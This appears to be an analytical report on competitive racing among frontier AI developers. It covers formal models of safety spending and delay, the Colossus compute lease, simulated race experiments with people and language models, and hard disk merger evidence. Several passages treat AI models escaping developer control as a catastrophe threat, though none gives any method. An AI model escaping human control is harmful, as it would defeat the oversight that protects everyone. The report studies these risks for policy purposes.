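It is hard to say whether today's five large developers are above or below the critical size. That depends on how much each would gain from winning, how much each would lose in a catastrophe and how much risk a given amount of safety spending removes, and nobody has measured any of these well. The model also treats speed and safety as competing uses of the same resources. In practice some work serves both, since customers pay more for an AI model that reliably follows instructions.

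### What a month of delay costs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much a month of delay must improve safety before a developer will accept the delay. The paper models a takeoff period, which begins with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to use for making its AI more capable. It devotes a fixed 5% to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe during the takeoff period destroys the value of every developer.

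Gan measures danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if it hasn't happened yet. The monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>, where *e* is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

Another month of delay gives safety researchers time to learn more before the most dangerous models arrive, but it also exposes the world to existing models for a month longer. Gan calls the net reduction in cumulative hazard, *H*, the value of a month, *V*. In his main scenario, where half of compute goes to capability research, the extra knowledge lowers cumulative hazard by 10.8% a month and the extra exposure raises it by 2.6%, so *V* is about 8.3% a month, a fall of 0.083 in *H*. If all three developers in the scenario delayed by a month, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%.

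Whether one developer would accept that month on its own depends on five quantities:

- *N* is the number of developers.
- *r* is the monthly discount rate, the fraction of its value that a payoff loses by arriving a month later.
- *Π* is the commercial prize, which goes to one developer.
- *B* is the value each developer has whether or not it wins the prize.
- *κ* measures how much a head start helps. Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by *e*<sup>*κ*</sup>.

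Suppose all *N* developers are tied, so each has a 1/*N* chance of winning the prize, and one considers delaying by a month. Gan assumes that the industry's hazard is the average of the developers' hazards, so one developer's delay produces only *V/N* of the safety benefit.

The delay costs the developer *r* through discounting. It also lowers the developer's chance of winning by *κ* × (1/*N*) × (1 − 1/*N*). The prize is worth *Π*, and the developer's whole expected stake is *B* + *Π/N*, so the lost chance costs it this fraction of the stake:

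$$\frac{\Pi \times \kappa (N-1)/N^2}{B + \Pi/N} = \frac{\kappa (N-1)\Pi}{N(\Pi + NB)}$$

The developer accepts the month only if the benefit, *V/N*, is at least as large as the two costs together. Multiplying everything by *N* gives Gan's condition:

$$V \ge Nr + \kappa (N-1)\frac{\Pi}{\Pi + NB}$$

He calls the right-hand side the hurdle. If a common rule set one speed for all developers, delay would lower the hazard from every developer and leave their chances of winning the prize unchanged, so the hurdle would be only *r*. The hazard externality accounts for (*N* − 1)*r* of the difference between the two hurdles, and the contest for the prize accounts for the rest.

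Gan sets *r* at 0.25% a month, *κ* at 0.075 and *Π* at three times *B*. With three developers, the first term is 3 × 0.25% = 0.75% and the second is 7.5% × 2 × 3/6 = 7.5%, so the hurdle is about 8.3%. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of developers, with Gan's results for each. The hurdle for five developers comes from applying his formula.

| Developers | *Nr* | Contest term | Hurdle (per month) | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
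|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.50% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% |
| Four | 1.00% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Five | 1.25% | 11.3% | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The results are the same with four developers as with five, because in both cases the developers put all their compute except the 5% for safety into capability research. Going from four developers to three lowers the probability of catastrophe by six percentage points, while going from three to two lowers it by 22. Even two developers race far more than they would under a common rule. That rule would cut capability research to 0.06% of compute, lengthen the takeoff period to 69 months and lower the probability of catastrophe to 6%.

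The hazard externality accounts for 0.5 of the 8.3 percentage points in the hurdle for three developers. It also leads each developer, which counts only a third of the hazard it causes, to give three times as much weight to its chance of the prize, relative to safety. Gan therefore removes each cause in turn. Without the contest, three developers would spend 0.33% of compute on capability research, with a 12% probability of catastrophe. If they kept the contest but each counted all the hazard from its own research, they would spend 3.1%, with a 33% probability of catastrophe. Both causes are needed to produce racing at 50%.

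These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of what real developers will do. The 18-month takeoff period and the 75% probability come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that three racing developers would spend half their compute on capability research and chose *κ* to produce that result. The row for three developers is therefore largely an input, and the other rows show what follows from it.

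A lower risk changes the results considerably. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the hurdle for three developers is 1.7% a month, and the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. If the probability is below about 12%, no value of *κ* makes three developers choose to spend half their compute on research. The median estimates in the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites are 5% to 10%, though those estimates aren't conditional on the full-speed takeoff he assumes.

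Two simplifications also matter for a shrinking field. First, each developer picks one share of its compute to devote to research and keeps it for the whole takeoff period, so it can't lower the share after gaining a lead or raise it after falling behind. Second, a developer's payoff excludes revenue from customers. Real developers need that revenue to pay for chips, so they would be reluctant to move 95% of their compute to research.

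### How the risks add up

Gan's averaging assumption means that five developers together are no more dangerous than one that spends the same share on research. This makes it easier to isolate incentives but seems unrealistic. If each developer trains its own model, and any of those models could escape control, each additional developer adds another chance of losing control.

Gan also solves the model with a fixed amount of hazard per developer. Each one then carries a third of the cumulative hazard *H*, however many there are, and the hurdle becomes

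$$V \ge 3r + 3\kappa \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)\frac{\Pi}{\Pi + NB}$$

With the same inputs, this comes to about 7.5% a month for five developers, 8.0% for four, 8.3% for three and 7.5% for two. As the field shrinks from five to three, each remaining developer's incentive to race rises slightly. This is because the chance of the prize makes up a larger share of what each developer expects to earn. It is three-eighths with five developers and half with three. In this range, that outweighs the effect of having fewer rivals to take the prize from. Total risk still falls in Gan's calculations, because each developer that leaves removes a source of hazard.

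*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), by one of the researchers behind the fixed-pool model, makes a stronger case for a larger field of developers. It assumes that looser restrictions make a technology more powerful, but that loosening them past some unknown point causes a catastrophe for everyone. The risk therefore depends only on the most reckless developer. Any more cautious developer could loosen its restrictions without adding to the risk, so in equilibrium they all end up equally reckless.

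What matters then is whether a developer gains by going slightly further than the rest. According to Polborn's equilibrium condition, the temptation to do so is proportional to

$$\frac{(N-1)\pi}{N(N+\pi)}$$

where *π* is the value of winning divided by the loss from a catastrophe. If winning is worth half as much as a catastrophe costs, the expression gives 0.073 for five developers, 0.083 for four, 0.095 for three and 0.100 for two. Each departure makes the survivors more reckless, until only one developer is left and the contest ends. If winning is worth ten times as much as a catastrophe costs, the values are 0.53 for five, 0.54 for four, 0.51 for three and 0.42 for two, so going from four to two makes them more careful. Two developers are the most reckless number whenever the prize is smaller than the loss.

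For people who would die in the catastrophe, the prize is almost certainly smaller than the loss. For a company, the prize may be larger, because shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth. Polborn also shows that if a small advantage almost guarantees victory, developers drop all their restrictions whenever there are two or more of them. Changing the number of developers then makes no difference unless only one remains.

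The models disagree largely because they combine risks differently. In Polborn's model, a developer that goes further than everyone else bears the full increase in risk that it causes, whether it has one rival or four. Under Gan's averaging assumption, it bears a smaller share of that increase with each additional rival, so the assumption itself makes the externality grow with the number of rivals. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a developer's carelessness matters only if that developer wins, which is also less likely when there are more rivals.

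The best assumption depends on the danger. A fixed hazard per developer suits accidents that could happen separately at each company, while Polborn's assumption suits a danger that depends on how far the most advanced developer has gone, such as the first system capable of escaping human control.

### What the survivors' compute changes

The models also differ in what happens to compute when a developer leaves. Gan keeps each developer's compute fixed as the number of developers changes, so his results apply when the departing developer's chips disappear or stand idle. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues keep the industry's total resources fixed, so each survivor has more when the field shrinks. Their finding on fragmentation therefore applies when the chips pass to the survivors.

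Suppose one of five developers leaves. If its compute passes evenly to the other four, each has a quarter more than if that compute disappears. In the model, this extra compute always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the conditional doom risk if four developers is below the critical market size, and raises it if four is still above.

Gan's formula for arrival dates gives a rough estimate of how much time extra compute would save. His 18-month takeoff period assumes that a developer spends half its compute on capability research. If the developer kept that share but had a quarter more compute throughout, it would finish in about 16.8 months, and with twice as much, in about 14.4 months. The gains are modest because Gan assumes that research needs four times the compute to go twice as fast.

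So the remaining developers may put a smaller share of their compute into speed and still develop faster. An observer who looked only at that share could conclude that the race had eased, even though less time was left for safety research.

If one rival takes all of the departed developer's compute, the field also becomes unequal. In Gan's scenario, a developer with double the compute would finish about 3.6 months before three rivals with unchanged compute. With *κ* at 0.075, that lead raises its chance of winning the prize from 25% to about 30%, assuming no developer changes its research share. The transfer would be much more valuable in a race where the head start counted for more.

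### Waiting for a rival to go first

All these models assume that a developer wants to be ahead. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes a situation in which a developer would rather let a competitor go first. The paper's model has two developers and two periods, and each developer decides when to release an AI that may turn out to be unsafe.

A developer that releases in the first period gets a larger market share. It may, for instance, collect user data or gain customers who later find it hard to switch. But if its AI is unsafe, it has to pay for part of the harm. A developer that waits can run private tests, which give an imperfect signal of whether its system is safe. It can also watch what happens to its competitor's release. The more similar the two systems are, the more the developer learns about its own.

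Whether developers release early depends on how precise their private tests are. If the tests are perfect, a developer learns nothing more from a rival's release and has no reason to wait for it. The advantage of being first can then lead both to release early, even though they would earn more together by testing. If the tests are imprecise and the systems are very similar, each developer may prefer to wait and learn from the other's release. Only one may then release early, or neither, even when their joint profits would be highest if both did.

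For a given first-mover advantage, whether two developers release early also depends on how dangerous the technology is. At low risk, both may release too soon. At a higher risk, they wait for each other more than is best for their joint profits. When the risk is very high, neither releases early, and an agreement between them would make no difference. Each may also release early only because it expects the other to, and this fear of missing out can widen the range of risk levels at which both rush.

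Choi and colleagues compare two competing developers with two that maximise their joint profits, as they would after a merger. A merger delays release if the developers were racing, but it can bring release forward if they were waiting for each other, because the merged company gets the full benefit of what it learns. Earlier release could harm the public, since the merged company would bear only part of the damage from a catastrophe. When that damage would be very large, the best outcome for society is usually that neither system comes out in the first period.

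This is an exception to the idea that fewer independent developers means less haste, but a narrow one. The model covers when to release a finished system, not how fast to train the next one, and a developer can delay a release while training a stronger system at full speed. Choi and colleagues also assume that a developer can withdraw an unsafe system and prevent any further harm. That assumption fits a faulty coding assistant much better than an AI that has escaped its developer's control, because the developer might not get a second chance after an escape.

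## Whether the remaining actors speed up when one leaves or slows

When a frontier developer leaves the field or slows down, its rivals may change their own speed for two reasons. Each rival now has a better chance of gaining the rewards of being ahead, which changes its motive to hurry. Rivals also have more resources if they take over the developer's chips, staff or customers. A remaining developer might feel less pressure to hurry but still speed up because it can now rent a competitor's data centre.

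In a catch-up response, the other developers speed up after one leaves, slows or falls behind. If they speed up enough, one developer's restraint changes who is in front but gains the world no extra time.

### When one developer slows down

In Gan's model, each developer chooses what share of its compute to use for capability research. The model also covers a developer that commits to a lower share and stays in the race.

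If several developers are level and one slows down slightly, each rival's chance of winning the prize goes up. This gives each rival a reason to slow down too, because it now expects to earn more and so has more to lose in a catastrophe. But it may also give each rival a reason to speed up, because a head start can add more to its chance of winning than before. In Gan's contest, an extra month of lead raises a developer's chance of winning, *p*, by *κ* × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *κ* measures how much a head start helps. This product is largest when *p* is 50%, so each month of lead adds more as a developer's chance rises from 20% towards 50%.

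When only two developers are level, each already has a 50% chance, so a slightly higher chance doesn't make a month of lead any more useful. That leaves only the reason to slow down. With three or more developers, the response depends on the size of the prize. Gan shows that rivals slow down if

$$\frac{\Pi}{B} > N(N-2)$$

and speed up if Π/*B* is smaller. Here *Π* is the prize, *B* is the value each developer has whether or not it wins, and *N* is the number of developers. The third column of the table restates the condition by dividing the prize by everything the developers could earn together, *Π* + *NB*.

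| Developers | Prize above which rivals slow down | The same prize as a share of the industry's value | Rivals' incentive if the prize is 3*B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0 | 0% | Slow down |
| Three | 3*B* | 50% | No change |
| Four | 8*B* | 67% | Speed up |
| Five | 15*B* | 75% | Speed up |

A small slowdown has a small effect. With four developers, a prize of 3*B* and Gan's *κ* of 0.075, each developer has a 25% chance of winning, and a month of lead is worth 2.41% of what the developer expects to earn. If a rival's restraint raises that chance to 27%, the month's value rises to 2.45%. With two developers, a rise from 50% to 52% lowers the month's value from 2.25% to 2.19%.

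The fewer developers there are, the smaller the prize needed to make them slow down when a rival does. With five developers, the prize has to make up three-quarters of the industry's value, while with two, any prize is enough. A smaller field is more stable in this respect, because one developer's slowdown is less likely to make the others speed up. Nobody has measured the prize for real developers, though. If the runners-up in AI can still earn good profits, *Π*/*B* is low, and in a field of four or five, the others would probably speed up when one slows down.

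The condition also applies only to small slowdowns among developers that are nearly level and free to speed up or slow down. In Gan's main scenario, four developers already put every chip they can into research, so they cannot speed up.

### How much one developer can achieve

Gan's main scenario, with three developers and a prize of 3*B*, is exactly on the boundary, so a small slowdown by one developer doesn't change the pace of the other two. A large slowdown makes them slow down too. The next table gives Gan's results for three levels of restraint, starting from a race in which all three developers spend 50% of their compute on research and the probability of catastrophe is 75%.

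| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if all three had to use the restrained share | Part of the common rule's benefit achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

A developer that almost stops its research reduces the probability of catastrophe by only about a quarter as much as a common rule would. Most of that reduction comes from the developer's own models being less dangerous. If its rivals had stayed at 50%, the probability would still have fallen from 75% to about 61%, so the rivals' response accounts for only about four points of the 18-point reduction. Their takeoff period lengthens from 18 months to about 20. Gan doesn't report the 61% or the 20 months, but both follow from his formulas.

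At 0.06%, the restrained developer needs 69 months to finish, about four years more than its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize drops from a third to about 1%. A company's board would find that hard to accept in exchange for two months.

These numbers are probably too favorable to the restrained developer in one way. In the model, its rivals know that it will stay slow for the whole takeoff period, and they choose their own shares once, at the start. Real rivals would have to guess whether the restraint will last, and one that expects it to end soon might see a chance to build up a lead first.

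### When one developer leaves

In Gan's main scenario, the two remaining developers cut their research share from 50% to 11% when the third leaves, but only to 35% when it stays and nearly stops. This is odd, because a rival that has nearly stopped is hardly more of a threat than one that has left.

The difference arises because Gan's main version averages the developers' hazards. With two developers, each one's research makes up half of the average, so each has a good reason to be careful. With three, that share falls to a third, even if one of them is almost idle. The difference disappears if each developer instead carries a fixed amount of hazard. The survivors would then accept a month of delay only if it lowered cumulative hazard by at least about 7.5%. They would also spend roughly 35% of their compute on research, and both figures hold whether their rival has left or nearly stopped.

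None of this includes the departed developer's chips. Gan's formula for the length of the takeoff period makes it possible to add them. If a developer spends a share *x* of its compute on research and has *m* times its original compute, it needs

$$T = 12 \log_2\left(1 + 1.83\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{xm}}\right)$$

months. With *x* at 50% and *m* at 1, this comes to 18 months. Suppose the third developer leaves and each survivor takes half of its compute, so that *m* is 1.5. If they keep their research share at 11%, they finish after about 25 months instead of about 28. The table extends this arithmetic, which is not in Gan's paper, to other cases.

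| What happens to the third developer's compute | Survivors spend 11% on research | Survivors spend 35% on research |
|---|---|---|
| It disappears or stands idle | 28 months | 20 months |
| Each survivor takes half | 25 months | 18 months |
| One survivor takes all of it | 23 months for that one, 28 for the other | 16 months for that one, 20 for the other |

In the middle column, the exit delays the finish considerably, but passing on the chips cancels a little over a quarter of that delay. In the right-hand column, the two remaining developers finish after 18 months, the same as the original three, so the exit removes one source of danger but gains no time. If one remaining developer takes all the chips passed on, it finishes two months sooner than any of the original three would have.

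The right-hand column is closer to the truth only if each developer is a separate source of danger. Both columns assume that survivors keep using the same share of their compute for research when they gain more. That is a strong assumption, because a survivor with a new lead could use a smaller share and still stay ahead.

Where a departing developer's customers go affects the remaining developers' motive to speed up as well as their means. Gan keeps the prize and the value of each remaining developer fixed when one leaves, so the departed developer's ordinary business vanishes. In reality, its customers would go to other developers. If they end up with whichever survivor wins, the prize grows from 3*B* to 4*B*, and the hazard reduction needed for two developers to accept a month of delay rises from 5.0% to 5.5%. If the survivors split the customers evenly, each has more to protect whoever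 wins, and the required reduction falls to about 4.3%. Both figures are well below the 8.3% required with three developers, so in Gan's main version, customers changing hands wouldn't by itself undo the effect of having one fewer rival.

A survivor that gains a rival's customers but not its chips has to serve them from its existing data centres, which leaves less compute for research until it can get more. Staff, by contrast, can move within weeks and bring knowledge of which experiments worked. Epoch AI recounts that when Meta was trying to catch up in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay. Researchers from a failed laboratory would probably find work quickly, but none of these models includes them.

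### The Colossus lease

SpaceX's lease of Colossus 1 to Anthropic is the clearest real case of compute passing from one frontier developer to another, and it shows how quickly that can happen.

The two companies announced the deal on 6 May 2026. Epoch AI lists the site's capacity as 276,000 H100-equivalents and its cost as $12.9 billion, and assumes that Anthropic was using it by 1 June. The site took 122 days to build (The Tech Capital, 2026), which was unusually fast, but taking over a rival's data centre was about four times faster.

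The lease added about 23% to Anthropic's compute and took away about 45% of SpaceXAI's, relative to Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025. Anthropic's research would have sped up by about 11% if the company had divided the new compute among its activities as it did the old, and if doubling research speed takes four times the compute, as Gan assumes.

The effect on research was probably smaller at first, because Anthropic wanted the chips for its customers. It had planned for its revenue and usage to grow tenfold in a year, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told developers that they grew at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had been limiting customers' use of its models. In its announcement, quoted in 512 Pixels' *Anthropic Taking Over All Capacity of xAI's First Memphis Data Center*, it promised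 the new capacity to subscribers and raised some of the limits. The new capacity may have let Anthropic avoid shifting chips from research to serving customers, but the company hasn't published figures that would show this.

Anthropic needed more compute to meet customer demand whatever xAI did, so the deal was not a catch-up response. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic had already agreed to large expansions with Amazon and Google in April, before the lease, and had signed up CoreWeave as another supplier. If Colossus 1 had not been available, Anthropic would presumably have kept looking elsewhere and paid more or waited longer.

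xAI wasn't leaving, either. Many people took the lease to mean that it had given up on Grok, which the programmer Simon Willison calls a misconception. Anthropic later booked part of Colossus 2, xAI's newer site, as well. But in May, xAI was aiming to expand that site to around 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what it had in total at the end of 2025. Anthropic's rent, which Epoch AI put at up to $15 billion a year, could help pay for such an expansion. A developer that rents out its chips may therefore be financing its own return, which makes this kind of retreat easier to reverse than a sale.

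### People in a simulated race

Gan's developers pick one speed and keep to it, so they can't respond when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) let people respond round by round. They recruited 471 people online, 340 of whom finished, and paired them as rival companies in a technology race.

In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in each round. Two Safe players earned 1 point each and two Unsafe players 2 each. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had taken more steps by the end won 100 points, worth £2.

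Only winners and players who tied risked losing all their points. A winner who chose Unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing them, depending on the version of the game, and one who chose it half the time had half that chance.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and neither held. They expected fewer Unsafe choices when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both versions. In the 10% version, which they added later, the figure was 64%. They also expected people's willingness to take risks in a separate gamble to predict their choices in the race, but it didn't.

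They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players, and the clearest was that players copied each other. For a player who was level with the opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is much weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step further behind multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.3. If position made no difference, chance alone would produce a pattern this strong about 5% of the time. Leaving out each player's first choice raises that figure to 11%. After choosing Unsafe themselves, players who were ahead were estimated to be more likely to choose it again than players who were behind. In a simpler analysis that doesn't separate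 these situations, there is no sign that players who were behind took more risks, and if anything the leaders took more.

Unsafe choices put a player ahead, so someone who likes to take risks will often be in the lead and will often choose Unsafe, even if being in the lead doesn't affect the choice. Fernández Domingos and Han try to separate these effects statistically, but they warn that their results are associations and don't establish what caused each choice.

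The title therefore implies more certainty than the data support. The copying matters more for a developer thinking of slowing down, and it is fairly good news, because a rival that copies will answer a Safe choice with a Safe choice. But two copiers that start out Unsafe will stay that way until one of them chooses Safe.

Copying also requires players to see what their opponents do. The experiment showed each player their opponent's last choice, steps and accumulated risk. A frontier developer can see which models its rivals release, but it doesn't know how much of their compute goes to research or how many safety tests they skipped. It could easily mistake a rival's slowdown for a delay before a big release.

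Other differences from real AI development are just as large. The players were strangers with a few pounds at stake, in races that lasted about ten rounds on average. A winner's setback hurt nobody else, so the game leaves out the hazard externality that drives much of the racing in the formal models. The game also can't show how the remaining players react when one leaves, because each race had only two players and ended if one dropped out.

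### Language models in races of three to five

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) extended the game to as many as five companies, with AI language models making the choices. The races of three, four and five companies used two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. In each race, copies of one model played all the companies. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices in these 180 races.

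| Companies in the race | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| Four | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| Five | 21.9% | 84.0% |

For both models, the share was highest with four companies, but it differed far more between the two models than between group sizes for either model. Even a steady trend would have been hard to interpret, because adding companies also changes the payoffs. Two companies that both choose Safe earn 1 point each per round, while five that all choose Safe lose 0.2 points each under the rule for larger groups. A player in a bigger group might choose Unsafe more often simply because Safe earns fewer points.

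Without special instructions, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was in the lead, 30% in the middle and 33% in last place, which fits the idea that laggards take more risks. But when Pham and colleagues told the model that it was running a company with a strong appetite for risk, the order reversed, to 63% in the lead and 50% in last place. They suspect the same problem as in the human data, that players who choose Unsafe more often end up in front. Position hardly mattered for GPT-5.4-nano.

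It isn't clear that the models understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out how a round had changed the race only 22% of the time. A model that loses track of who is ahead can't be responding meaningfully to its position.

In the two-player game, where the comparison included larger models, the share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for one of Google's Gemini models. For people, it was 56%. These results show how particular models respond to particular prompts, but they are very weak evidence of how the heads of AI companies would act.

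A better test would start with three players and remove one halfway through. In one version, the departed player's resources would vanish, and in another, the remaining two would receive them. Comparing the versions would separate the effect of losing a rival on the players' motivation from the effect of gaining its resources, which neither experiment does.

### Why a pause is hard to interpret

When a leading developer pauses its training, its rivals' releases over the following weeks can't show how the pause affected their pace.

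Timing is the first difficulty. A model released three weeks into a rival's pause was mostly finished before the pause began, though the pause might have affected its release date. Any real response would appear many months later, in models and data centres that the developer hadn't started when the pause began.

Frontier developers also grow so fast that ordinary growth can look like a reaction. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grows fourfold a year, which is about 26% every two months. A rival that expanded its compute by a quarter during another developer's two-month pause could be following plans it made the year before.

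The event that leads one developer to pause can also affect its rivals. If a developer pauses after a security failure, its rivals may check their own systems and slow down too, in response to the failure rather than the pause. A developer may also pause because its newest model is unusually capable. Since the leading developers tend to make similar advances at similar times, its rivals may be about to release strong models of their own.

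Many pauses would also be too limited to provoke much of a response. A developer can stop training one model while still training others and serving customers. If its rivals expect it to resume within weeks, they have little reason to change construction plans that take years. Their lack of reaction to a short pause is therefore weak evidence of what they would do if the developer stopped for good.

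More useful evidence would be a dated change in a rival's plans, such as bringing forward a scheduled release, moving chips from customers to research, or taking over a supply contract that the pausing developer had given up. Outsiders can sometimes see when a data center changes tenant, as they did at Colossus 1. But a catch-up response would probably begin with how a rival divides its compute between research and customers, which outsiders almost never see.

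## What happened in other industries that shrank to a few firms

Frontier AI is too young to show how developers respond when a rival leaves for good, because companies plan research and factories years ahead. Some older industries shrank to a few firms long enough ago for economists to study the results. The best-studied is the hard disk drive industry, whose products store computer data on spinning magnetic disks. It went from about a dozen makers to three in twenty years. Like AI developers, disk makers had to keep paying for research and for equipment that soon went out of date.

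### Hard disk drives

*Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2016) models the hard disk industry from 1996 onwards. Slides on the same research (Igami and Uetake, 2019) put the industry's HHI at 806 in 1985, 2,459 in 2011 and 3,832 in 2013, equivalent to about twelve, four and 2.6 equal-sized firms. The 2011 figure is close to the 2,220 for the five frontier AI developers, so the disk makers' last consolidation, from five firms to three, is an especially useful comparison.

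Each month in the model, at most one randomly chosen firm can act. It can close down, pay for research, offer to buy a rival or carry on as before. Research raises its productivity by one step, which makes its disks cheaper to produce. A firm that buys a rival gets the higher of their two productivity levels plus a random bonus that averages one step, because the merger combines their engineers' know-how. A newcomer also has a chance to enter. Every firm then earns a profit that depends on its own productivity and its rivals'.

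Igami and Uetake assume that demand for disks will end on a fixed date, December 2025 in their main version. This lets them solve the model backwards, working out what a firm would do in the last month, then in the month before given what comes next, and so on back to 1996. They choose the costs of research and mergers that make the model's firms behave as much like the real ones as possible. For example, if firms often merged for little extra profit, merging must have been cheap.

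In the solved model, a firm's chance of investing in research rises steeply as the number of firms goes from one to three, then levels off. A monopolist has little reason to invest, because an improved product would mostly take sales from its existing one. With two or three firms, each has to improve before the others do. Beyond three firms, strong firms keep investing more as rivals are added, though by smaller amounts each time, while weak firms often invest less because they expect to go out of business anyway. Firms in general behaved more like the strong ones in the industry's early years and more like the weak ones later.

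A plateau means that each surviving firm does about as much research as before, but the industry's total can still fall. If six firms become three and each invests as often as it used to, total research halves.

The curve is limited as evidence in two ways. The industry never had fewer than three makers in these years, so the steep part comes from the model rather than from observing a monopoly or a duopoly. Igami and Uetake also assume that the industry's main technical trend, a doubling of the amount of data that fits on a disk roughly every twelve months, continues however many firms there are. The curve therefore shows how hard firms try to cut their costs relative to the trend, but it can't show whether mergers slowed the trend itself.

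### Where to stop mergers

Igami and Uetake then simulated the industry under different merger rules. Their baseline stops mergers once three firms remain, which was close to actual US policy. Between 1996 and 2011, US authorities blocked none of the high-tech mergers that would have left four significant competitors, a third of those leaving three, and all of those leaving two or one.

The table combines the welfare results from the 2016 draft with the industry outcomes from the 2019 slides. Welfare is the benefit to buyers plus firms' profits. The other columns cover the whole simulated history.

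| Fewest firms that mergers may leave | Welfare compared with the baseline | Average number of firms | Mergers | Closures | Innovations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | −14.6% | 5.8 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 45.5 |
| Two | −4.7% | 6.1 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 47.8 |
| Three (baseline) | 0 | 6.2 | 4.2 | 7.7 | 48.8 |
| Four | +0.21% | 6.3 | 3.6 | 8.1 | 49.4 |
| Five | +0.26% | 6.4 | 3.1 | 8.6 | 49.9 |
| Six | +0.24% | 6.5 | 2.7 | 9.0 | 50.5 |

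Allowing mergers all the way to monopoly more than doubles the firms' profits but reduces buyers' benefit by about a quarter. Rules stricter than the baseline achieve very little, because a regulator can forbid a merger but can't keep a weak firm in business. Raising the limit from three firms to six prevents about 1.5 mergers but causes about 1.4 more closures. A merger ban among AI developers could fail in the same way if the smaller ones can't pay for their compute.

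Strict merger rules also discourage investment long before they block a merger. A firm is worth more to its owners if it can one day buy its rivals or sell itself to one, so more firms enter and invest when mergers are easy. The best policy in the draft is therefore for the government to promise never to block a merger, then break that promise when three firms remain. This raises welfare by 0.62%, but Igami and Uetake point out that it would only work once.

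The 2016 draft concludes that regulators should block mergers when five or fewer firms remain. The published version, Igami and Uetake (2020), finds that the usual threshold of three is about right. Between the two versions, they extended the data to 2016 and gave the buyer more bargaining power in a merger. They also estimated the cost of advancing the best technology separately from the cost of catching up with it, and found that advancing it costs more.

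The estimated fall in sales from a 1% price rise also changed, from about 0.84% in the draft to slightly over 1% in the 2019 slides. Under the draft's estimate, a monopolist could always earn more by charging more, so the draft had to leave out the 5% of buyers willing to pay the most to keep the monopolist's price finite.

None of this explains the new conclusion very well, because the slides still show limits of four, five and six doing slightly better than three. Even in the draft, the best limit was only 0.26% better. In a post for LSE Business Review, Igami and Uetake call the gain from stricter rules negligible. They probably moved from five to three mostly because they changed how much weight they gave to a tiny difference. Their finding that one or two firms would be much worse than three stayed the same through every revision.

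Even the choice between one firm and six makes only a modest difference to the pace of research. The strictest rule in the table produces 11% more innovations than the loosest, and raises the average level of the industry's best technology by only about 1%. But these averages understate the effect of a monopoly because they include the many years before the mergers happened.

### From five firms to three

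Three deals in 2011 and 2012 cut the number of hard disk makers from five to three. Seagate bought Samsung's disk business, and Western Digital bought Hitachi's. The European and American authorities made Western Digital give up Hitachi's production lines for 3.5-inch desktop drives, which went to Toshiba. Seagate and Western Digital ended up with about 40% of the market each and Toshiba with 20%.

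Bennato, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Mergers and innovation*, compared the survivors' research before and after these deals. They collected each firm's research spending as a share of revenue, its new patents, the number of new models on Amazon and the price per gigabyte. For a fair comparison, they combined the merging firms' figures for the years before the deals too.

Every disk maker was involved in the mergers, so none could be used to estimate what would have happened without them. Bennato and colleagues instead used makers of flash memory, a rival storage technology without moving parts, as a comparison group. This group had 41 firms for research spending and patents, but only eight for product models and prices. A statistical method called matrix completion treats the disk makers' results without a merger as missing entries in a table and fills them in using the disk makers'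 own earlier record and patterns among the flash firms. The estimated effect of the mergers is the gap between these values and the actual results.

| Firm | Research spending as a share of revenue | New patents per quarter | New models per quarter | Price per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | +2.7 percentage points | −4.8 | +4.1 | −32% (could be chance) |
| Western Digital | +2.3 percentage points | −4.5 | −4.9 | −29% (could be chance) |
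| Toshiba | No separate figures for disks | −7.1 | +0.8 | −36% |

These estimates assume that the effects began in spring 2013. Moving that date a year earlier or later changes the size but not the direction of the results for research spending, patents and models. The estimated fall in Toshiba's prices is less reliable because it disappears with the later date.

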